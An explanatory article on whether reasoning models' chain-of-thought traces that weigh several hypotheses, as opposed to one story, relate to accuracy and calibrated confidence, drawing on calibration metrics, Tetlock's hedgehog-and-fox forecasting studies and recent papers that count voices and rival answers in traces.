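# One story or several hypotheses in model chain-of-thought: accuracy and honest uncertainty

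## What the two styles are and how confidence is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a hard question immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. The idea started as a way of prompting models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which language models got considerably more answers right after generating intermediate steps, sometimes when the prompt simply asked them to think step by step.

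A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers, whether or not the user asks for one. The training usually involves reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the outputs that earn a reward become more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that this method became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because a computer can automatically check results in mathematics and programming, so the reward need not depend on human preferences. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a trace that argues for one explanation earns the same reward as a trace that compares five, provided both reach the same answer.

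According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, a model writing a trace restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the ones that fail. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, call such behaviours "slow thinking" and add that reasoning models often write phrases like "I think" and "maybe", which other language models rarely produce. Alternatives and expressions of doubt therefore appeared in the same kind of text at about the same time, which is probably one reason people confuse them.

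Two settings affect what a trace looks like, and the first is how the model picks its tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one. Under sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce a different trace on each run, and sometimes a different answer. Researchers can then measure the model's confidence by the share of runs that give the same answer, such as nineteen out of twenty, without asking the model for a number.

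The other setting is the reasoning budget, the number of tokens or the level of effort that a user allows for the trace. OpenAI's developer guide lists effort settings from "none" to "max", with the options varying by model, and gives trace lengths from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic explains that effort is soft guidance in Claude models and that only a separate cap on tokens sets a strict limit. With a bigger budget, a model can examine more explanations, but it can also use the extra tokens to argue further for its first one.

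Commercial products mostly hide the trace. OpenAI charges for it without returning the raw text, and Anthropic returns at most a summary, which a second model writes. This affects any measure of confidence that relies on counting words. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) studied four models with full traces and three with summaries. It found no hedges, meaning words or phrases that signal doubt, in 18% of the full traces and 35% of the summaries. Summarising may well remove hedges, but the models also differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries had no hedges 53% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's had none less than 1% of the time.

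### The hedgehog and the fox

The names of the two styles come from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." In *The Hedgehog and the Fox* (1953), an essay on Tolstoy's view of history, Isaiah Berlin concedes that the line may mean only that the fox's cunning fails against the hedgehog's single defence, but he uses it figuratively. To him, hedgehogs such as Plato, Dante and Dostoevsky relate everything to one central vision, while foxes such as Aristotle, Shakespeare and Pushkin pursue many ends, often unrelated or contradictory.

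Berlin warned in the essay that the division between hedgehogs and foxes becomes absurd if pressed, and he later told the interviewer Ramin Jahanbegloo that he had meant it as "a kind of enjoyable intellectual game". Others took it further, including the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, who sorted human forecasters into the two types. Berlin's own main example, Tolstoy, fitted neither type. He argued that Tolstoy was by nature a fox but believed in being a hedgehog, and so gave a misleading account of his own work. A model's trace can similarly misdescribe the computation that produced its answer.

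Berlin classified whole minds as hedgehogs or foxes, but here the terms describe the text of a single trace. A single-narrative, or hedgehog, trace develops one candidate explanation and argues for it. A plural, or fox, trace states two or more rival explanations and compares them. The same model can write both kinds when it is sampled several times on the same question.

### One question, two traces

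Suppose an engineer asks why a company's website goes down at about 2:10 every night, and supplies the server's logs. Here is an invented single-narrative trace:

> The site goes down around 2:10. The backup starts at 2:00, so maybe the backup is the problem. Perhaps it loads the whole database into memory. Memory climbs from 2:00, which I think fits. The machine might then run out of memory and kill the web server. Answer: the nightly backup. Confidence: 70%.

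And here is a plural one:

> Four things could explain a crash at the same hour every night: the backup, a certificate renewal job, a full disk, or a burst of outside traffic. Traffic is flat from 1:00 to 3:00. The disk is only 60% full when the site crashes. The renewal job runs only on Sundays, but the site goes down every night. The backup is using 14 of the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory at 2:09, and the site stayed up on the one night the backup didn't run. Answer: the nightly backup. Confidence: 95%.

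The two traces give the same answer. The second covers four hypotheses without hedging and ends at 95%, which looks about right given that three of the causes conflict with the logs and the fourth is supported by a night without a backup. The first covers one hypothesis and hedges in four of its five sentences of reasoning. Removing "maybe", "perhaps", "I think" and "might" would leave a story about the backup that examines just as much, though a reader who skims may well think the first trace is more open-minded because it sounds tentative. Its 70% could also have been 95% without a change to any other word.

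The number of hypotheses in the trace, the amount of hedging in its wording, and the stated confidence (the probability the model assigns to its final answer) are three different quantities. They are often correlated, but an experiment that measures one does not measure the others.

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, scored exploration of distinct explanations and hedging separately in the same traces. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence, and had another language model rate its traces on ten unfamiliar datasets. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the exploration score fell from 1.22 to 1.16, while the hedging score rose from 0.87 to 0.92. These changes are small and come from one model and an automated judge. When the researchers also rewarded traces for covering the evidence and for reasoning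 from evidence towards an explanation, both scores rose, to 1.53 and 1.37. The two can therefore rise together, but a change in one is weak evidence of a change in the other.

Hedges help predict whether an answer is right. In Pandey and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the models answered about 80% of questions correctly overall and 96% of those where the trace or summary had no hedges. This does not show that confident wording causes correct answers, since models are presumably less likely to write "maybe" or consider a second explanation when a question is easy.

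The confidence behind a particular hedge is less stable. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges such as "perhaps" consistently, even if differently from people. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they took each sentence containing a given hedge, sampled further answers to the same question, and used the share of those answers that did not contradict the sentence as the model's confidence in it. They averaged these shares to give each hedge a value between 0 and 1. Within one task, that value predicted the confidence behind new uses of the hedge with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different task, the error was 0.12 to 0.29.

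The order of the hedges also varied between tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of phrases by confidence correlated at 0.88 between tasks, but only at 0.27 once Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. The model separated hedged from unhedged sentences fairly consistently, but ranked the hedges themselves much less consistently. The prompt had invited these hedges, which appeared in answers. Unprompted hedges in the middle of a trace could be more or less consistent.

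Some researchers replace the loose vocabulary with a deliberate signal. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a special marker that a model can emit inside its trace to signal doubt. This gives four cases: a right or wrong answer, with or without the marker. The dangerous case is a wrong answer with no marker. Unlike the marker, a percentage attached to the final answer can distinguish a 55% guess from an 85% one.

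A model's confidence can also change while its answer stays the same. Yoon and colleagues show this with a question whose answer is the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. They cut the trace off after each successive token and made the model give its answer and confidence. The answer was Cleisthenes every time, but the confidence rose when the model recalled a supporting fact, fell when it brought up Pericles as an alternative, and rose again when it rejected him. This is only one illustrative trace, but it shows that a model can consider an alternative without being persuaded by it, which the final answer alone would not reveal.

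### Scoring confidence against correctness

If the backup turns out to be the cause, that does not show that 95% was the right confidence, because 70% would have been just as compatible with the outcome. Stated confidence can be tested only over many answers. The standard measures use only the model's stated confidence and whether its answer was right, so a researcher who wants to know whether plural traces lead to better confidence has to measure the traces separately.

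Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Mei and colleagues formally define a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p, the answers it gives with confidence p have probability p of being correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated over the year but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same on rainy and dry days.

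Suppose a model answers twenty questions, stating 90% confidence in ten of its answers and 60% in the other ten. It gets seven of the first ten right and six of the second.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

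The 90% bin has a gap of 0.20 and the 60% bin has none. Each holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A perfect ECE would be zero. Mei and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 in this example.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the first ten answers total 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50. The second ten, at 60%, total 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40. Dividing the combined 4.90 by twenty gives 0.245. Lower scores are better, and this one is only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by giving 50% confidence every time.

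**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The model has 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, which makes 91 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 28 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 18, and the two are tied in 45. The AUROC is therefore (28 + 22.5) ÷ 91, or about 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is what random confidence would give on average and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

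Pandey and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.745 for stated confidence and 0.751 for a score based on the ratio of hedges to checking phrases such as "let me check". Adding the two scores gave 0.790, so the wording of the trace carries some information that the stated number does not.

The blind spots of each measure show up when the same twenty answers, 13 right and 7 wrong, come with different confidences:

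| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 70% in place of 90%, the rest unchanged | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 20% for every right answer, 10% for every wrong one | 0.555 | 0.420 | 1.00 |

ECE is perfect in the third row, even though the confidence there doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. ECE also averages within bins, so an overconfident answer and an underconfident one can cancel out, and the result depends on where the researcher draws the bins. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it is the same in the first two rows and perfect in the last, even though the model there gives its correct answers only a one-in-five chance of being right.

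A model can also get a high AUROC for reasons that have little to do with its ability to detect its own limits. Yoon and colleagues found non-reasoning models that stated 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the multiple-choice options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to pick the nearest one. Both numbers were much too high, but the options had still shown the models which answers were doubtful, and this raised their AUROC above that of some reasoning models.

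The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination, and it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. A score of 0.245 could come from inflated confidence or from an inability to tell good answers from bad, and the score alone does not show which. The score also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that gets 95% of an easy test right and states 95% confidence every time scores 0.048 with no discrimination, so Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are weak evidence of which model is more honest about its doubts.

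## What studies of human forecasters found about the two styles

The idea that foxes judge better than hedgehogs comes mainly from research on political and economic forecasters. Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for almost twenty years for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, new edition 2017). According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field.

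Each question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might strengthen, keep or lose its position at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Accounts of the study disagree about its size. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, a radio segment, gives more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007), in its summary of a talk by Tetlock, gives 28,000 forecasts. The larger figure is about three times the smaller, probably because it counts every outcome separately.

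Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from hedgehog to fox, largely using a questionnaire about how they preferred to think. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", while foxes often used "however", "although" and "but", and were happy to say "maybe". Tetlock's foxes both weighed opposing considerations and hedged, so their results can't show which of the two habits matters.

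Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. Neither years of experience nor forecasting within one's own specialty made a similar difference. Some hedgehogs argued that they had only just missed, or that they had made the safer mistake, but foxes stayed ahead when Tetlock adjusted the scoring for these defenses.

Their lead was over other experts, though, and experts as a group barely beat a rule that gives every outcome a one-in-three chance (undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse). Simple algorithms that predicted the recent past would continue beat the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Collins cites an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that hard questions and a narrow choice of answers made the one-in-three rule look better than it was. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why algorithms beat the experts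 on the same questions.

Averaging the forecasts within each group also removed most of the difference in accuracy between hedgehogs and foxes. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, whereas the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs evidently made bigger errors in different directions, which suggests that their problem was overconfidence more than lack of knowledge. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs also shifted their views by only 19% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 59% for foxes, according to CXO Advisory's summary of the book.

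### When more scenarios made foxes worse

Foxes did badly in one of Tetlock's experiments, which is directly relevant to traces that consider several hypotheses. Tetlock tried out on some of his experts a technique that consultants sell to businesses as a remedy for overconfidence, in which clients imagine a wide range of futures and construct a full story for each (Econlib, 2006).

One question, asked around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, was whether Canada would break up. The experts' probabilities for the simple version added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. According to Collins, the probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes.

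Suppose a forecaster gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up. She then considers four ways it could break up, finds each plausible and gives each 20%. She also gives 50% to each of two ways it could stay together. Her probabilities now add up to 180%. If she scales them down to total 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 80 ÷ 180, or 44%. That is more than double her original figure, though she has learnt nothing new about Canada.

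Something similar happened to the foxes, who tended not to return to their original forecasts after adjusting their probabilities to add up to 1. Their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'. Listing more hypotheses can therefore do harm if each one gains weight just because it is easy to imagine. The plural trace about the crashing website avoided this problem by using the logs to rule out three of its four causes.

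### What written reasons reveal

Tetlock used a questionnaire that experts answered about themselves. Later researchers looked for style in forecasters' written reasons, the closest human counterpart to a reasoning trace. Many of these texts come from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the tournament, in which five teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events less than a year away. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, whose members could add a written rationale to each forecast.

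Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied that team's rationales along with others from a 2019 tournament. They focused mainly on two features. Dialectical complexity is how much a writer grapples with competing perspectives, which software scored from 1 to 7. A comparison class is a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. One question in the 2019 tournament was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer. One forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which at least gives a starting point for estimating a frequency.

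The researchers averaged each person's scores and correlated the averages with accuracy. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among 485 forecasters in 2019, the correlation was .20 for dialectical complexity and .18 for comparison classes, but only .11 for elaborative complexity, which means giving multiple reasons for the same conclusion. In the earlier tournament, the correlation was .28 for dialectical complexity and .32 for comparison classes.

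Hedging was a less dependable sign of accuracy. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" correlated with accuracy at .17 in 2019, but at .03 in the earlier tournament, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In that earlier tournament, forecasters trained in probability were more accurate and used less tentative language.

Neither of the more successful measures counts hypotheses. A forecaster who gives one reason to expect a missile launch and one reason to doubt it is weighing considerations about a single event, which is only loosely like comparing four possible causes of a crash. Using comparison classes resembles the fox style even less, since a forecaster can argue single-mindedly from one base rate.

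Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, tested whether language alone could identify good forecasters. They collected 55,099 forecasts with written reasons by 2,284 people on a public website, Good Judgment Open, and ranked the people by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty. Their best classifier could tell the top 200 from the bottom 200 with 77% accuracy, and the top 1,000 from the bottom 1,000 with 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When it ranked people by their first written rationale alone, 67 of its top 100 were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast, which can't be measured until the outcome is known, put 62 such forecasters in the top 100.

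The 500 best forecasters on the site made more uncertain statements than the 500 worst. For 19 financial analysts, Zong and colleagues then compared each person's more and less accurate forecasts of company earnings, and found the opposite pattern. An analyst's notes contained fewer uncertain statements when the forecast was more accurate. The researchers suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, but that anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. The analysts who hedged more did tend to have smaller errors, but the correlation was weak and 19 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

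### Which patterns of reasoning predicted accuracy

In the largest of these studies, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 55,463 rationales from the 2011–2015 tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning. GPT-4o gave each pattern 0 if it was absent, 1 if the evidence was mixed and 2 if it was clearly present. The researchers combined the scores using LASSO, a form of regression that gives a weight of zero to any pattern that adds little to the rest.

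The combined score correlated at .51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The same procedure gave a correlation of .39 with older text measures, which included word lists and the 2022 study's measures of dialectical complexity and comparison classes. For single forecasts, the correlations were .19 for the combined score and .06 for the older measures. These are lower partly because of luck. A forecast that correctly gives an event a 10% chance will still look bad the one time in ten that the event happens.

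GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of the old questions, so the researchers applied the same weights to forecasts about events in 2025, after that data ended. They still found correlations of .46 for forecasters and .16 for single forecasts. GPT-4o's input also included each forecaster's probability as well as the rationale, so part of its advantage over the older measures may come from the probabilities rather than the rationales.

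These are the weights for the patterns most relevant to the two styles, and for a few of the strongest patterns. The weights can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Pattern | What GPT-4o looked for | Weight, single forecast | Weight, forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and rationale align | Doubt in the text matches the probability | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Timing | Attention to the time left on the question | +0.001 | +0.032 |
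| Inevitable or impossible | Outcome presented as bound to happen, or unable to | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Actively open-minded | Search for contrary evidence, readiness to change | 0 | +0.003 |
| Dialectical reasoning | Considerations that point in different directions | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario reasoning | Several possible futures | 0 | 0 |
| Speculative terms | "Could", "might" | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Confirmation bias | Evidence for a favoured outcome only | −0.010 | −0.017 |
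| Inside view | No use of past cases | 0 | −0.027 |
| Extreme confidence | Outcome presented as nearly certain | −0.019 | 0 |
| Simplification bias | A complex situation made too simple | −0.005 | −0.036 |

The two patterns closest to a plural trace, dialectical reasoning and scenario reasoning, have no weight in the LASSO model. They may still have been related to accuracy, because LASSO also drops a pattern when others carry the same information. Still, the bad habits associated with hedgehogs, such as oversimplifying and looking only for supporting evidence, predicted poor forecasts better than the good habits associated with foxes predicted good ones. The combined score was also better at identifying weak forecasters than at distinguishing good ones from the very best.

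The researchers found much the same when they combined the older measures to predict a forecaster's accuracy. Comparison classes had a weight of 0.048 and dialectical complexity only 0.004. Most of the apparent benefit of dialectical complexity in 2022 may therefore have come from things that tend to accompany it.

Near-certainty and words like "could" and "might" predicted lower accuracy, while calling an outcome inevitable or impossible predicted higher accuracy. The pattern with the largest positive weight suggests an explanation for these seemingly contradictory results. Forecasts tend to be more accurate when the doubt in the text matches the probability, so strong language is fine when the case is strong.

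I would not lean heavily on any single row, however.

The scores depend on whether GPT-4o scores the patterns together or separately. When the researchers had it score simplification bias without the other 59 patterns for comparison, it found at least some of this bias in 494 of 500 rationales.

### From people to models

An argument from these studies to the conclusion that language models should write plural traces needs all of the following to be true:

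1. People who weigh competing considerations forecast more accurately.
2. What people write reflects how they reached their forecasts.
3. The style itself improves accuracy, and is not just more common among people who are abler or work harder.
4. Differences between people carry over to differences between traces from one model.
5. Habits that suit political forecasting also suit the questions that models answer.

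Weighing considerations was modestly linked to accuracy in Tetlock's panel and in both tournaments. The main exception is the scenario exercise, in which people had to consider more possibilities than they would have chosen to.

It is harder to know whether rationales reflect people's reasoning. Forecasters wrote them for teammates and other readers, and Karvetski, Huang and colleagues warn that rationales can omit reasons that are hard to put into words and include justifications invented afterwards. In the last year of the 2011–2015 tournament, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that these reports correlated at only .29 with the comparison classes their software detected in the text. The software was imperfect, but at least one of these two measures must be a poor guide to what the forecasters did.

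Forecasters who write for readers also have an incentive to write what readers like. In the same tournament, other forecasters rated how useful some of the rationales were. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues found that these ratings correlated at .62 with a measure of length and at .07 with forecast accuracy, while length had almost no relationship with accuracy. Readers did better in the 2025 data, where their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the combined score did (.19 against .16). Unlike a rationale, a model's trace comes before the answer, so it may influence the answer.

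The claim that style causes accuracy has the weakest support. In the 2019 data, dialectical complexity and comparison classes both correlated with rationale length at more than .70. They predicted accuracy better than length did, so they measure more than length, but effort could still explain a good part of the result. When Karvetski, Huang and colleagues followed forecasters from one season to the next, the number of forecasts a person made per question correlated with accuracy at .52, almost as high as the .55 for the combined text score. Accuracy in the previous season had a stronger correlation than either, at .70.

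Experiments can separate style from ability because researchers assign the training at random. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that probability training, teamwork and putting the best forecasters together improved both calibration and resolution, a measure close to discrimination. But these interventions changed much more than style. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared 214 newcomers from the later seasons who had probability training with 199 who didn't. The trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts. It also used more dialectical and scenario reasoning when the researchers did not adjust for length. The two groups were almost equally accurate. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result shows that people can learn to write more like good forecasters without forecasting noticeably better.

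Comparing traces from one model is more like comparing one analyst's forecasts than comparing different analysts. Ability stays fixed but question difficulty varies, and the financial data show that this can change the sign of a relationship. Like the hedges that Pandey and colleagues counted, traces with several hypotheses could accompany more wrong answers just because the questions were harder. A fair test has to change the style while keeping the model and the questions the same.

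The tasks also differ. The tournament's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, so even excellent reasoning left real doubt. In a mathematics problem, one correct derivation can settle the answer, and a model that finds it early gains little from considering other hypotheses. The human evidence is therefore most relevant to forecasting events and diagnosing faults from incomplete evidence, and least relevant to the mathematics and programming problems on which developers commonly train models.

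## How many hypotheses a written trace contains

To compare plural and single-narrative traces from the same model, a researcher has to count something in the text. Studies have counted voices, rival answers, changes of approach and checks, and a trace can have many of one and few of another. Here is another invented trace about the website that goes down every night:

> Is it the backup? It starts at 2:00 and the site goes down at 2:10, so it's the backup. Wait, are both times in the same time zone? Yes, they are. But can a backup really use that much memory? Let me work it out from the size of the database instead. The database is 12 gigabytes and the machine has 16, so yes. It's the backup.

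The table compares it with the earlier trace that went through four possible causes.

| What to count | Definition | This trace | Trace with four causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | Stretches of text that read like different speakers | 2 | 1 |
| Rival answers | Different final answers that come up in the trace | 1 | 4 |
| Changes of approach | Moves to a new way of reaching or testing an answer | 1 | 0 |
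| Checks | Tests of an answer that the trace already contains | 2 | 0 |

Whether a trace contains several hypotheses depends only on how many rival answers it contains. The new trace sounds like a planner arguing with a sceptic, but it includes only one possible cause, the backup.

In mathematics, at least, reasoning models recheck an answer far more often than they propose a new one. For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark every line that proposed a final answer in 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. More than 90% of the proposed answers after the first repeated the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with the right one. A long trace full of "wait" can therefore contain only one hypothesis. The method misses any idea that a model drops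 before it proposes its first answer, and on harder problems the first answer came later.

### Voices

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models are more accurate partly because their traces resemble a conversation between people with different views. They collected traces for 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas. They compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The models in each pair share a base model, but developers trained the second to follow instructions, not to write long traces.

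Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviours in each trace:

- **Question and answer:** the text asks a question and later answers it.
- **Perspective shift:** the text moves to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach.
- **Conflict of perspectives:** the text disagrees with or corrects something earlier, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- **Reconciliation:** the text combines conflicting views into one.

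The researchers compared Gemini's counts with a human rater's, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.86 for conflicts, 0.74 for perspective shifts, 0.66 for reconciliation and 0.63 for questions and answers.

Reasoning models write longer traces, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given phrase. Kim and colleagues therefore compared models on the same problem and adjusted for the logarithm of trace length in words. After this adjustment, the share of traces with more than one perspective shift was 21 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 38 points higher for QwQ-32B than for its counterpart. For conflicts, the difference was 29 points for QwQ-32B, and the paper's main text gives no figure for DeepSeek-R1. The adjustment's accuracy depends on the assumed relationship between length and behaviour, especially if few traces from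 the two kinds of model are equally long.

The difference in style looks real, but these definitions are broad. Under them, a model's correction of its own multiplication counts as a conflict of perspectives, even if the model used only one approach to the problem.

Kim and colleagues also asked Gemini how many distinct perspectives each trace contained. The reasoning models averaged roughly three and the other models fewer than two. To test whether Gemini could count speakers, the researchers gave it 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the names removed. Its counts correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. But each debate had between two and eight participants, so the test didn't measure how often Gemini finds several speakers in a text by one person.

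The number of voices in a trace may be a poor guide to the number of hypotheses. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 is given a series of chemical reactions and asked how many distinct kinds of hydrogen atom the final product has, with four options. Gemini found five perspectives in the trace, including a "critical verifier" and an "associative expert". For a long stretch at the start, these voices dispute the structure and behaviour of one starting chemical, which may well be useful, but none of them argues for any of the four options.

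The trace does not show that the model contains several distinct agents, either. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether such text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The model may also just have learnt that certain phrases tend to precede correct answers.

### Does the conversational style cause better answers?

Conversational behaviours were more common on harder problems, so simply comparing right and wrong answers could be misleading. Kim and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of experiment in which they changed the style themselves.

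The first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened it in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few numbers to combine into a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

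Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy on the puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made all four conversational behaviours more frequent, even after adjusting for length.

It is less clear that the extra perspectives caused the improvement. The average trace gained about six checks of a result against the target, but only about one perspective shift and one conflict. The paper's sample traces also differ in more than their voices. Without steering, the model wrote one short paragraph and used numbers that the puzzle hadn't supplied. With the feature strengthened, it tried different combinations until one worked. The feature may have triggered a general habit of trial and error, with expressions of surprise as a side effect.

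Randomly chosen conversational features helped much less. They raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than randomly chosen non-conversational ones, so most of the doubling seems specific to the surprise feature.

The second kind of experiment changed a model's training. Kim and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model without instruction training, and rewarded it for correct answers and the right format on the same kind of puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. Questions and conflicts became more common, although the researchers never rewarded them. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learnt to reach answers with fewer of them.

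The researchers then trained two more versions, which first studied worked solutions to the same 500 or so puzzles. One version saw dialogues between two, three or four characters, and the other saw monologues. Both then went through the reward training:

| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
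| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

This is Kim and colleagues' best evidence that the style itself matters, because both conditions used the same problems and correct answers. The accuracy gap remained in Llama, but the two versions of Qwen eventually reached almost the same accuracy, so for Qwen, dialogue made learning faster without making the final model much better.

The dialogues and monologues also differed in more than the number of speakers. In the paper's example dialogue, the characters first reach 20, notice that they need 32 and recalculate. The example monologue goes straight to the right answer and checks it once. If these examples are typical, the dialogues taught the models how to recover from a failed attempt, which monologues could also teach. Both characters in the example dialogue work towards a single solution, so it doesn't teach the model to compare finished alternatives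 either.

Models trained on the dialogues also learnt faster on a very different task, telling true political claims from false ones. The baseline for that task was a model that hadn't been trained on any worked solutions, so the result doesn't show that dialogues transfer better than monologues.

Kang and colleagues trained models on traces cut off at points from the first to the sixth proposed answer, keeping the total amount of text constant. Models trained on the longest traces were about 4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of the gain came from getting the first answer right more often. Training on traces that continue past the first answer can evidently help a model without making it any better at correcting itself.

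### Rival answers

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to counting hypotheses in *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They define an answer candidate as a value proposed in the trace as a possible final answer, and a reasoning transition as a shift in perspective or strategy. Human annotators counted both in traces from five models on three mathematics competitions. Models with more candidates and more transitions per trace tended to be more accurate.

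This correlation is weak evidence. Five models and three competitions give at most fifteen data points, each an average over many traces. The models differ in size, training data and method, any of which could affect both accuracy and the number of candidates. Liang and colleagues argue that ability can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they consider the stronger model, did not consistently beat a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not trained as a reasoning model, so the comparison also reflects a difference in training. Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show that the traces with more candidates within one model are the ones with right answers.

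A candidate isn't always a new hypothesis either. In the example the researchers gave their labelling model, a trace reaches the result that an angle is 50 degrees and then repeats it, and both mentions count as candidates. Their example of a transition is "Wait, maybe I messed up the daily progress", which could equally start a check.

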